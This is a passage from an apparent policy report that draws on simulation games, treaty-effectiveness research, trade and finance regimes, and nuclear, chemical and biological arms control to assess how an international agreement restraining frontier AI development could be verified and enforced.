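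No team delayed the release of its most advanced system because of an immediate safety concern, although facilitators offered that choice in almost every game. Games often went better when players had paused development earlier. In quite a few games, the side losing the race attacked the leader to stop it. The facilitators therefore concluded that a successful agreement might have to limit the race beforehand and also guarantee each state's political independence after one of them built such a system.

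Role-play can reveal how an agreement might fail. Players who had kept their models safe for most of a game sometimes discovered near the end that a rival had stolen them, a danger that a treaty limiting only each side's own training would not address. But these games cannot show how often real agreements would fail, because the game's rules influence the outcome. The designers made companies race ahead unless governments acted, and the facilitator's secret question prompted teams to consider cheating.

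The record of the games is also weak. It relies on the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and write the paper. They filled in written reports for only 17 of the 43 games. Eight games were held entirely online, and none of the others took place in China. Most players were from Europe or the United States and felt more comfortable in Western roles. The Chinese government usually appeared more consistent than the American one, but this mainly reflects how Western players imagined it.

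### What happened after real treaties

*International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (Hoffman, Baral and colleagues, 2022) combined decades of statistical research to find out whether treaties achieve their aims. The team searched 11 databases, went through 24,096 records and found 224 studies that estimated a treaty's effects in numbers, according to Hoffman's article for Democracy Without Borders. The review covered only treaties involving more than two countries, and its combined estimates used the 82 higher-quality studies.

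The protocol *International law's effects on health and its social determinants* planned to group the studies by policy field, enforcement mechanism, number of countries and research design, among other features. Since the studies measured very different outcomes, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, an estimated effect divided by its standard error. This puts results on child labour and trade on one scale, but it measures how clearly a study detected an effect, not how large the effect was, so even a trivial change can produce a high Z-statistic with enough data.

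The review covered treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues, security, and trade and finance. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman report that only the trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Studies linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more child labour, and the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade to less. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards and then face few consequences for breaking them. They acknowledge that researchers have not studied many treaties rigorously enough to show a benefit, so the lack of a measured effect does not prove that a treaty failed.

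Outside trade and finance, the only design choice associated with better results was an enforcement mechanism, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules showed no such association. Treaties negotiated among fewer countries tended to do better, perhaps because negotiators in large groups weaken the text until everyone can accept it. Effects were also larger in studies that measured from a treaty's signing rather than from its ratification or entry into force. Poirier and Hoffman infer that negotiating and signing may themselves influence governments.

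These findings are evidence against an AI treaty that relies on reports alone. They don't show that inspection would fail if inspectors' findings triggered a penalty, because the oversight body studied could only publish criticism.

### Who joins a treaty, and why that matters

States choose which treaties to join, and those that join may differ from those that stay out. Suppose 100 states consider a treaty that bans a certain practice, and 60 of them never meant to use it. If 50 of those 60 join and no one else does, every member complies with the ban, but only 10 of the 50 non-members do. If we compare members with non-members, the treaty seems to have raised compliance from 20 to 100 per cent, even though no state changed its behaviour.

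Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that states keep most of their treaties partly because most treaties require little that the members would not have done anyway. When an agreement requires a large change, states are more tempted to cheat and enforcement becomes more necessary. Perfect compliance with a modest treaty is therefore weak evidence that the same states would comply with a demanding one.

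A dispute over International Monetary Fund rules shows how hard it is to tell whether a treaty changes states' behavior or attracts states that would have behaved the same way without it. Beth Simmons (2000) found that governments that had accepted a duty not to restrict payments for ordinary international transactions were less likely to impose such restrictions. In *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (2005), Jana von Stein argued that much of this difference arose because the governments that accepted the duty were already willing and able to comply. Simmons and Daniel Hopkins replied in the same year by comparing states that had accepted the duty with similar states that had not, and still found an effect. Researchers can match states on income or past policies more easily than on their governments' private intentions.

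Selection could also distort the finding on enforcement in either direction. Treaties with penalties will look more effective than they are if states accept penalties only when they already intend to comply, and less effective if negotiators add penalties mainly where the temptation to cheat is strongest.

An experimenter can avoid this problem by assigning each group its rules, but the problem returns when players choose for themselves. In the trade experiment, when trade was less valuable and votes carried a commitment, linked groups contributed 100 per cent in the final rounds and unlinked groups 25 per cent. The linked groups had voted for linkage, so they may have been more cooperative to begin with. Comparing the averages for all groups under each voting rule is a fairer test, because Barrett and Dannenberg chose the voting rules.

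### From students and past treaties to AI developers

The experiments and the treaty statistics have different weaknesses, so findings they share are more credible. Both suggest that review without penalties has little effect. Grading did not clearly raise students' contributions, and Hoffman and colleagues found no benefit from oversight or transparency rules in most fields. Both also suggest that agreements work better when participants lose something by cheating or staying out. The two agree only partly, however, because the students who knew the danger threshold cooperated almost perfectly with no penalty beyond the disaster itself.

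Trade treaties may work because countries can punish a cheat directly. As Barrett and Dannenberg explain, trade takes place between pairs of countries, so a country can answer a broken promise by raising tariffs on the cheat alone. A state cannot withdraw the benefits of a stable climate from one polluter. An agreement among many states to restrain AI looks more like the climate case, but if only the United States and China were involved, each could respond directly to the other. The treaty review offers little guidance on such a deal because it left out agreements between only two countries.

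The students in the experiments could see exactly how much each of them contributed, whereas an AI developer could train a model in secret. The students also risked a few euros in a short session, while a government might be risking its security for decades. Larger stakes could make governments more careful or more tempted to cheat, and the experiments cannot show which.

In most of the experiments, generous students could make up for some of the shortfall left by others. But two groups in the 2012 experiment failed because of a single member, which may be the closest parallel to one reckless AI developer undoing everyone else's restraint.

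A student who made a promise also carried it out personally, whereas a government that signed an AI treaty would depend on companies with their own reasons to race. In the role-playing games, players representing American companies often acted without their government's knowledge, much more often than players representing Chinese companies.

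## Agreements enforced through access to markets

A government can put pressure on a foreign company without sending officials abroad if it controls something the company needs, such as access to customers, bank transfers or ports. Four regimes use this pressure to spread common rules for chemicals, banking, transport and tax. Each relies on national authorities acting mainly within their own borders, not on a world regulator.

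### The Montreal Protocol

Governments adopted the Montreal Protocol in 1987 to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its first targets included chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays and foams. Member states agree on a timetable for each group of chemicals, and each state applies that timetable to its own producers and traders. Members must also report their figures and license imports and exports, according to the World Trade Organization's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*.

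The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with non-parties, the states that have not joined. *Article 4*, as published by the UN Environment Programme, required members to ban imports of the original chemicals from non-parties from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. Members also had to ban imports from non-parties of listed products containing the chemicals, unless they had objected. They could not offer new subsidies, credit or insurance for exporting equipment that would help non-parties make the chemicals. A manufacturer that moved to a non-party to escape the rules would therefore lose its customers in every member state. Nordhaus's climate club would charge outsiders a tariff rather than ban the trade.

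The penalty depends more on a state's conduct than on its membership in the treaty. A non-party can trade freely if the members find that it fully complies with the controls and it has submitted data showing this. A state that has joined the treaty but not accepted the controls on a particular chemical counts as a non-party for that chemical.

The treaty's rule was weaker for products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. Members only had to work out by 1994 whether restricting such imports was feasible. A customs officer cannot find a chemical that is no longer in the product, and a regulator would have similar trouble identifying software written with a banned AI model.

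Poorer states had extra time to comply. From the early 1990s, richer members also paid into a fund that has since spent billions of dollars helping these states switch to other chemicals.

Every UN member state has now joined the Montreal Protocol, and production of the chemicals it first covered has almost ended. The encyclopedia entry *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that the ozone layer will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 across much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

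It is hard to tell how much of this success came from the trade restrictions, because the payments and new substitutes arrived in the same years. Chemical companies could sell the substitutes to their existing customers, and DuPont, the largest CFC producer, backed a phase-out in 1988. The US government had also estimated that the value to the country of avoided skin cancers would far exceed the cost of cutting CFCs even if no other state followed, so the United States, at least, did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

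The best-known violation took place inside a member state. By 2010, reported production of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had fallen close to zero. But in 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions had been rising since about 2012. A year later, they used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers.

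The trade ban could not deter these producers, because China was a party to the treaty and they were breaking Chinese law. Scientists detected them only because the gas drifts across borders, and that took about six years.

### The Financial Action Task Force

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) reaches far more companies, though its standards have no treaty behind them. Lawfare described it as a 65-person body in Paris that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but governments that accept them pass laws requiring banks to find out who really owns an account and to report suspicious transactions. About once a decade, visiting experts evaluate each country's laws and how well they work.

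FATF can publicly list countries with serious weaknesses. Its "grey list" names those that have promised to fix them by an agreed date. *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) named 22 countries and territories in June, and FATF removed four in October without adding any. The "blacklist" contains only Iran, North Korea and Myanmar, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026). FATF asks governments to take countermeasures against Iran and North Korea, such as limiting financial transactions, and to require extra checks on dealings with Myanmar.

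National regulators can encourage caution about customers from grey-listed countries, even though FATF does not ask banks for extra checks on all of them. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026), for example, urges firms to consider the list when they assess the risk of a business relationship. A bank that finds customers from listed countries too risky or too expensive to check may turn them away.

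In *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019), the political scientist Julia Morse found that listing led international banks to move resources away from listed states and significantly increased the number of states with laws against terrorist financing. According to her later book, *The Bankers' Blacklist*, when foreign banks cut lending, banks in the listed country lobby their own government for reform.

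In *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021) called the evidence for this financial pressure mixed at best. A re-analysis with a more complete record of listings found no significant link between listing and cross-border bank liabilities, portfolio investment, foreign direct investment or World Bank aid. One likely reason is that banks already consult many competing lists and buy detailed risk profiles of individual clients, which are more useful to them than a rating of the whole country.

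Both findings about behaviour could still be right, because a government that expects listing to hurt its economy may change its laws even if listing would do no damage. But such a threat could weaken once enough listed countries noticed that investors had stayed.

Passing a law is also easier than applying it. FATF's president said in October 2026 that 84 per cent of the outcomes its evaluators had assessed in the least developed countries showed low effectiveness, according to The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. Some of those governments may lack the staff and money to comply. Others may adopt the laws mainly to leave the list, which is opponents' most common criticism of the system.

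FATF has influence because banks almost everywhere need access to a few financial centres. The states that host those centres have less to fear from it. FATF has never put the United States on its list, although its 2016 evaluation gave the country the lowest rating for making the true owners of companies known.

### Aviation and shipping

Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration has assessed whether foreign aviation authorities meet the standards of the International Civil Aviation Organization. If an authority fails, airlines from the authority's country can keep their existing US flights but cannot add new ones, and US airlines cannot sell seats on the existing flights under their own codes.

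The rating covers the regulator, so even a well-run airline suffers if its government supervises airlines badly. This gives the airline a reason to press for reform, much as the banks had in Morse's account. Mexico lost its top rating in May 2021 and regained it in September 2023 after changing its aviation law. India took about 15 months to recover from a downgrade in 2014. Both governments might have made some reforms anyway, but the timing suggests that access to American airports mattered.

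Regulatory arbitrage is routine in shipping. The International Maritime Organization, a UN body, oversees the main conventions on safety and pollution. The country that registers a ship, known as its flag state, is responsible for applying them, and shipowners can choose their flag state. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands register more than two-fifths of the world's tonnage, most of it for foreign owners. Critics call such registers flags of convenience, because a country that earns fees from shipowners may hesitate to inspect their ships strictly.

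Ports provide a second check, because local inspectors can board a foreign ship when it docks and detain it until the crew or owner fixes serious defects. Under the main conventions, ports must treat ships from non-member countries no more favourably than ships from member countries, so a shipowner gains little by registering outside the member countries. European authorities have coordinated inspections since 1982 under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, which Canada joined in 1994. They share results, inspect riskier ships more often and can ban those detained repeatedly.

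About 4 per cent of these inspections led to a detention in 2022 and 2023. Inspectors concentrate on ships they already suspect, so that figure does not measure the safety of the world's fleet. The records of individual flags are more informative. Liberia and the Marshall Islands have generally done well in the Paris ratings, so a register can compete for foreign owners without protecting unsafe ships. Frequent detentions make a flag less attractive to owners who want to use European ports.

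The checks miss ships that avoid strict ports. Since 2022, many old tankers have carried Russian oil to buyers outside the countries that imposed sanctions, sailing under the flags of countries that supervise their ships poorly or even under false flags. Inspectors in Rotterdam have little power over such a tanker as long as the ports at both ends of its voyage accept it.

### The global minimum tax

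The global minimum tax makes it costly for a state to stay outside. In 2021, more than 135 states and territories agreed that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in every country where they operate. The rules, known as Pillar Two, cover groups with revenue above €750 million, according to the International Bar Association's *Unpicking Pillar Two*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, coordinates the system. No government has to adopt the rules, but participants accept that others will apply them, according to the OECD's *Tax Challenges Arising from the Digitalisation of the Economy* (2026).

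Suppose a company from state A earns €100 million in state D, which taxes the profit at 5 per cent. Leaving aside an allowance for staff and equipment, the company has paid €10 million too little. D can collect that sum through a domestic top-up tax. If D does not, A can collect it from the parent company. If neither does, C and other countries where the group operates can collect it under the undertaxed profits rule. Staying out therefore doesn't let D give the company a tax advantage, and it leaves the €10 million for another government to collect.

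This incentive has worked on tax havens. Bruegel's *Has the global minimum tax survived Trump?* (2026) reports that 46 states and territories had a domestic top-up tax by January 2026, including most of those with low or no corporate tax. In *Do Tax Havens Win Under Pillar 2?*, Speck (2026) notes that Guernsey, Jersey and Bermuda now expect large gains in revenue, and asks whether they will compete for multinationals in other ways, such as through tax incentives.

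The United States was much harder to bring in. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump declared that the agreement had no force in the United States. His government regarded the undertaxed profits rule as extraterritorial, because it would let other countries tax American groups on profits made outside their borders. Congress then drafted a retaliatory measure, section 899, that would have heavily taxed US income flowing to countries that used the rule.

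Bruegel argues that EU countries had large enough markets to apply the rule to American companies anyway. The EU could also have pointed out that changing its tax directive required unanimity. But EU countries feared retaliation, and Washington suspended its threat only after France and Germany gave way in June 2025. Some EU states were still objecting in December, according to A&O Shearman's *The side-by-side package and the global minimum tax* (2026), but the 147 members of the OECD-led group reached a deal on 5 January 2026.

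Under this "side-by-side" arrangement, groups with a US parent can opt out of both the parent-level tax and the undertaxed profits rule in other countries. They remain subject to the US minimum tax on foreign profits, which is set at 14 per cent and based on the average rate a group pays worldwide. A group that earned €100 million in a country with no tax and €100 million in a country with a 28 per cent tax would already average 14 per cent and could owe the United States nothing more. Under the original rules, other governments could have collected €15 million on the untaxed profit.

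The country with no tax can still collect that €15 million itself, because the exemption does not cover domestic top-up taxes. A government that exempted American groups from its top-up tax would risk losing the tax's official recognition. Hoekstra (2026), answering for the European Commission, rejected the claim that the deal had suspended minimum taxation of US companies, noting that these taxes still apply. However, a draft European Parliament committee report warned that the revised rules put European companies at a disadvantage against American ones, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Minimum Tax Rules Hobble Europeans, EU Parliament Report Warns* (2026).

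The rest of the system has continued to grow, and more than 60 countries had implemented the tax by August 2026, according to GGI Global Alliance's *Cross-border Tax Planning After OECD Pillar Two* (2026). Governments assessed their own laws until September, when participants agreed on how to review one another's, according to Mondaq's *OECD Releases New Pillar Two Guidance, Updated GIR And Framework* (2026). Ireland is now writing the American exemption into national law while keeping its domestic top-up tax, according to Legal 500's *Irish Finance Bill* (2026). By 2029 participants must examine the deal's effects, including whether companies have restructured to benefit from it.

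American pressure weakened the rules that taxed profits made in other countries but did not affect each country's right to tax profits made within its own borders. A US government that rejected an AI agreement could make similar threats against foreign rules on how American companies train their models in the United States. Rules on what those companies sell abroad would have a stronger legal basis, but the US government could oppose them too. Bruegel expects Washington to keep combining its complaints about foreign taxes with those about the EU's regulation of digital companies.

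### How AI developers compare

The four regimes differ from one another in ways that matter for AI.

| Regime | Companies to reach | What complying involves | What authorities can observe | Need for foreign access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Few CFC producers, many users | Switching to substitutes | Chemicals in goods and in the air | High for exporters |
| FATF | Thousands of banks | Checks on customers | Laws, bank records | High for international payments |
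| Aviation and shipping | Many airlines and shipowners | Maintenance, training and supervision | Ships in port, regulators' work | Essential on international routes |
| Global minimum tax | Multinationals with revenue above €750 million | Paying more tax | Company accounts | High, since they operate abroad |
| Possible AI agreement | About nine frontier developers | Testing models, or not building them | Released models, but little of their training | Varies by company |

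Nine companies are easier to monitor than thousands of banks. However, each one matters more to its home government, which may protect it as the US government protected American multinationals from the minimum tax.

A CFC producer could sell its customers a different coolant. Similarly, a developer that has to test a model before release can usually sell it afterwards. But if an agreement stopped the developer from building more capable models, the developer would have no equivalent product to sell.

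Foreign authorities can test a model once it is on sale, much as inspectors can board a ship in port. They cannot test it while a company is training it or using it only internally, and neighbouring countries cannot detect training by measuring gases in the air, as they can with some pollutants. Restricting market access therefore works better for enforcing rules about releasing models than rules about creating them.

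Some developers could manage without access to foreign markets. The United States and China both have large home markets, and Z.ai already relies heavily on public-sector clients in China. An open-weight model can also spread through a market where its developer sells nothing. Chips offer governments more leverage, because they are physical goods that many developers must buy from abroad. But that leverage weakens once the chips are delivered, because they can go on training models for years.

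## Arms control agreements enforced through inspection

Restricting market access does little to help a government regulate laboratory work that never reaches a customer. Arms control negotiators have faced this problem for decades, and some of their agreements let foreign inspectors into reactors, missile factories and chemical plants. The inspectors check whether a state is keeping its promise, but they cannot punish violations, so other states decide how to respond.

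### How nuclear safeguards work

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 checks at over 1,300 sites.

Each state first declares the type, quantity, location and use of its nuclear material, as the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics* explains. Inspectors then compare a plant's records with the state's reports and check that the material is there, which the IAEA's *Verification and other safeguards activities* likens to auditing a bank. They count and weigh items, measure radiation and send small samples to a laboratory.

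The accounting works because uranium does not vanish. A plant that starts the year with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg should hold 105 kg. If inspectors measure only 97 kg, the state has to explain the missing 8 kg. A small gap may come from measurement error or residue in the pipes, but a large one suggests someone has removed material.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on seals, cameras and almost 300 unattended monitoring systems, some of which send data to its headquarters in Vienna. Inspectors also take samples that can reveal traces of undeclared material or activities. The IAEA draws a conclusion about each state every year.

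Inspectors who find non-compliance report it to the IAEA's director general, who informs its 35-nation Board of Governors. The board tells the state to correct the problem and reports the non-compliance to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, stresses that the board can act without proof of a weapons programme if the IAEA cannot verify that no material has gone to weapons. A state therefore cannot protect itself simply by keeping inspectors away from the evidence.

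Only the Security Council can order sanctions that bind every state, and any of its five permanent members can veto them. Carlson counted six states that the board had reported by 2022: Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria.

### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Before the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA inspectors regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. After the war, the ceasefire terms gave them much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Some of the work had taken place in buildings they had not entered at a site they had been visiting.

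The IAEA's board responded in 1997 by approving the Model Additional Protocol. A state that accepts it must declare all aspects of its nuclear fuel cycle and give inspectors broader access, so the IAEA can look for undeclared activities as well as check declared ones. But each state decides separately whether to accept the protocol.

In 1992, samples taken by IAEA inspectors suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had admitted. North Korea refused them access to two suspected waste sites, and the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. A deal with the United States froze the programme for several years but collapsed in 2002, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. It announced its withdrawal from the NPT in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006. The treaty allows a state to leave on three months' notice if it decides that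 extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

Iran's case has lasted longer. The board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006 for failing to cooperate with an investigation, and the Council imposed sanctions. A 2015 deal with six powers suspended the sanctions in return for limits on enrichment and unusually intrusive inspections. The United States left that deal in 2018, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the board found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared material and sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day, and the United States joined on 22 June. By the end of the month, the IAEA had withdrawn its inspectors.

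Before the attacks, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. If enriched further, that would be enough for ten weapons by the IAEA's standard, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. A year later, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) could give no information on the stockpile's size or location. Satellite images showed regular traffic near the entrance to a tunnel complex at Isfahan where Iran had stored such uranium, but not what was inside.

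In September 2026 the IAEA's board voted 23 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council again. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) considered action unlikely because Russia and China had voted against the resolution and can veto any response. In the quarter before November, inspectors visited only the undamaged Bushehr power plant, according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (2026). Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that Iran had declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan in 2025 but had never let inspectors see it.

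A senior Iranian lawmaker said on 23 November that parliament was ready to legislate for leaving the NPT, according to *Iran's Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* (TASS). Six days later, Iran's nuclear chief said that the IAEA could not demand access to the bombed sites unless it condemned the attacks, according to *Iran Sets Condition For IAEA Nuclear Inspections* (Republic World, 2026).

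The Additional Protocol addressed the poor detection that Iraq had exploited. In North Korea and Iran, inspectors detected serious problems years before the crisis, but other governments could not agree on a response that worked. Bombing Iran's plants set back its ability to enrich uranium but also left the IAEA unable to say where the existing uranium was.

### Inspectors in private chemical plants

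The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, is a closer match for AI because its inspectors enter ordinary private factories. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague sends them. The convention's 193 member states may not make, keep or use chemical weapons, and each must make it a crime for people and companies within its jurisdiction to do any of these things.

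The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists by risk. The nerve agent sarin is on the strictest list. Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics, is on the least strict one. A plant that makes more than 30 tonnes a year of a chemical on that list must declare it, and a plant that makes more than 200 tonnes is also subject to routine inspection. Compute thresholds for AI could work the same way, with one for reporting and a higher one for inspection.

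Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, public or private. The accused state has no right to refuse, and only a three-quarters vote of the OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection. The state may cover equipment or log off computers to protect unrelated secrets. No member requested a challenge inspection in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because an accusation harms diplomatic relations and finding no violation would embarrass the accuser.

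National law can narrow what a treaty allows. In the United States, the government needs a warrant if a company refuses to let inspectors in. The law Congress passed to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and bars inspectors from sending samples to laboratories abroad.

The Chemical Weapons Convention limits trade with countries that have not joined, much as the Montreal Protocol does. Members may not trade chemicals on the two stricter lists with these countries, and may export chemicals on the third list to them only if the buyer's government certifies that the use is peaceful. The main American chemical industry association supported joining the treaty in 1997, partly because its member companies would otherwise have lost foreign customers.

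By July 2023, member states had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, about 72,000 tonnes. The worst violations have come from a government rather than a company. Syria joined in 2013, but its forces kept using chemical weapons. In 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed an extension of the investigation that was naming those responsible. The following year, members voted to let the OPCW, where no state has a veto, name them itself, and in 2021 they suspended Syria's voting rights. The penalty was mild and came after Syria's government had survived the worst of the war.

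### A weapons ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans a whole class of weapons but has no inspection body. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto action.

The Soviet Union, one of the treaty's three official sponsors, secretly expanded its weapons programme after signing. Much of the work took place in a network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The authorities blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned the programme's true scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged it in 1992.

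Governments negotiated over inspections from 1995 until 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. American officials argued that inspections would expose the secrets of companies and biodefence laboratories without catching cheats. The objection had some merit, because a small laboratory can make a dangerous pathogen with the same equipment it uses to make a vaccine. AI companies could make the same argument about their training methods.

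### Two rivals inspecting each other

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to eliminate their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Each side's inspectors visited the other's bases and watched it destroy the weapons, and no international body took part.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, recounts that thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile plant in Votkinsk, Russia, for thirteen years and checked that no truck leaving it carried a banned SS-20 missile. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. The Votkinsk plant still made a permitted missile that partly resembled the SS-20, so satellites could not show whether it was also making the banned one. Because the inspectors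 worked mainly at the gate, neither side had to show the other how it built its missiles.

The right to inspect expired in 2001, but the ban continued. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own, and by then neither side had inspectors who could help settle the dispute. American officials also complained that China, which had never joined, was building large numbers of missiles in the banned range. The United States gave the required six months' notice in February 2019. The treaty ended that August, and sixteen days later the United States tested a missile that the treaty would have banned.

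An AI agreement between the United States and China could come under the same pressure if a developer in a third country caught up.

### The Alva Myrdal Centre's comparison

These well-known cases may not be typical. The Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament at Uppsala University keeps a database of 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) reports that in 40 per cent of cases, the weapons these agreements regulate are under no oversight. About 60 students, researchers and arms control professionals spent two days in April 2026 analysing the data for lessons about AI, so their findings are preliminary.

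Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in agreements made between 1959 and 2015, and sorted them by who did the inspecting. *Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, uses the same data to show that in agreements between two states, the parties themselves ran 58 of 61 mechanisms. In agreements with more parties, an international body ran 18 of 38. International bodies ran 21 per cent of all mechanisms, but nine of the 13 that involved challenge inspections. They also used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as states that inspected one another.

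Two-party agreements had a different advantage. They account for all ten clauses that forbid interference with the other side's satellites and similar surveillance, and for all seven bans on concealment.

In *Trust but Quantify*, Wan, Miars and colleagues (2026) scored 31 agreements from 0 to 100 on the strength of their verification. The score combines six features, including the number of mechanisms, the depth of access and whether inspections start automatically. The team chose the weights, giving the most to the first two. The table adds what later happened to the eight agreements whose scores they discuss.

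| Agreement | Parties | Score | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|
| START I (long-range nuclear arms) | United States, Soviet Union | 58.7 | Expired in 2009 |
| New START (its successor) | United States, Russia | 56.8 | Expired in February 2026 |
| INF Treaty | United States, Soviet Union | 53.7 | Ended in 2019 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Iran and six powers | 48.8 | Collapsed after the US exit in 2018 |
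| Open Skies (observation flights) | More than 30 states | 36.5 | United States and Russia left |
| BWC | Nearly all states | 18.8 | In force |
| Antarctic Treaty | More than 50 states | 17.4 | In force |
| Seabed Treaty | More than 90 states | 13.8 | In force |

Agreements on more dangerous weapons scored about 14 points higher on average, but the Biological Weapons Convention is a large exception. Wan and colleagues attribute such exceptions to politics. The United States and the Soviet Union each wanted strict inspections of the other and could insist on them. The Iran deal does not fit that explanation, because inspectors checked only Iran, which was under heavy sanctions.

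In this group, the agreements with the strongest verification have all ended and those with the weakest are still in force. This doesn't show that inspection shortens a treaty's life, because negotiators may add strict checks, like penalties, mainly where the temptation to cheat or leave is strongest. Few states had plans to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, for example, so they had little reason to break or leave a treaty banning them there. The scores also measure only what a treaty's text provides for, not how well states complied.

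The teams draw different lessons for AI. Andersson Sundén and colleagues favour constant remote monitoring by a new international body. Suspicious data would trigger visits automatically, so no state would have to accuse a powerful rival. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing laboratories under two-party agreements. Wan and colleagues expect states to accept reporting duties more readily than deep access to AI systems and training data. Another Alva Myrdal Centre (2026) analysis of the database links the survival of any such agreement to domestic politics, in particular whether anyone at home will accept the burden of keeping it.

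### How far the nuclear analogy holds

The case for comparing AI with nuclear technology begins with hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips in large buildings that use a great deal of electricity, and inspectors can count these chips as they count the centrifuges that enrich uranium. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, concluded that with enough preparation, the foreseeable difficulties would be no worse than those that nuclear inspectors have managed. The preparation includes secure ways to check what chips have done without exposing private data, and an initial inspection system that governments could expand quickly in a crisis. Schwab, in *Arms control trigger mechanisms*, instead describes AI as a field that cannot be adequately physically inspected.

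An inspector can find an AI chip, but the chip doesn't carry a physical trace of every calculation it has performed, whereas surfaces in an enrichment plant may carry traces of enriched uranium. Nuclear inspectors can also detect stolen uranium by checking a plant's stock against its records. This method fails for software because copying a trained model leaves the original in place. Under the INF Treaty, American inspectors monitored the gate of the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, but watching a data centre's gate would not stop someone from sending a model out over a cable.

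Most nuclear material, like most AI, is for civilian use, and the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel or bomb material. But inspectors can measure how enriched the uranium is. Power reactors usually need less than 5 per cent and weapons need about 90 per cent, so the 60 per cent material in Iran was an obvious warning. No instrument gives a comparable reading for AI. As Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe, one cluster of chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons, so inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous.

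That judgement requires expertise that inspectorates would struggle to afford. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of nuclear and chemical inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, compared with $500,000 to $3 million for senior engineers in frontier AI. They also estimate that AI capabilities change on cycles of 6 to 24 months, while the CWC's procedures from 1997 still largely work. A compute threshold can become outdated as developers learn to do more with the same chips, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb changes little.

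The CWC covers private chemical plants through national law, so the leading role of companies in AI is not by itself an obstacle to inspection. But chemical companies had little wish to sell nerve agents, whereas a frontier developer's most dangerous model may also be its most profitable. The developer's training methods are also among its most valuable secrets, and an inspector who learned them could pass them to a competitor without taking any documents.

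The NPT exempts the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 from the comprehensive safeguards it requires of every other member. The United States and China, home to the frontier AI developers, are among the five, so the world's best-known inspection system does not bind them as it binds Iran. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) suggests that a broad AI agreement might likewise give leading AI powers permanent seats or extra votes. That could persuade them to join, but it could also let them block a finding against themselves.

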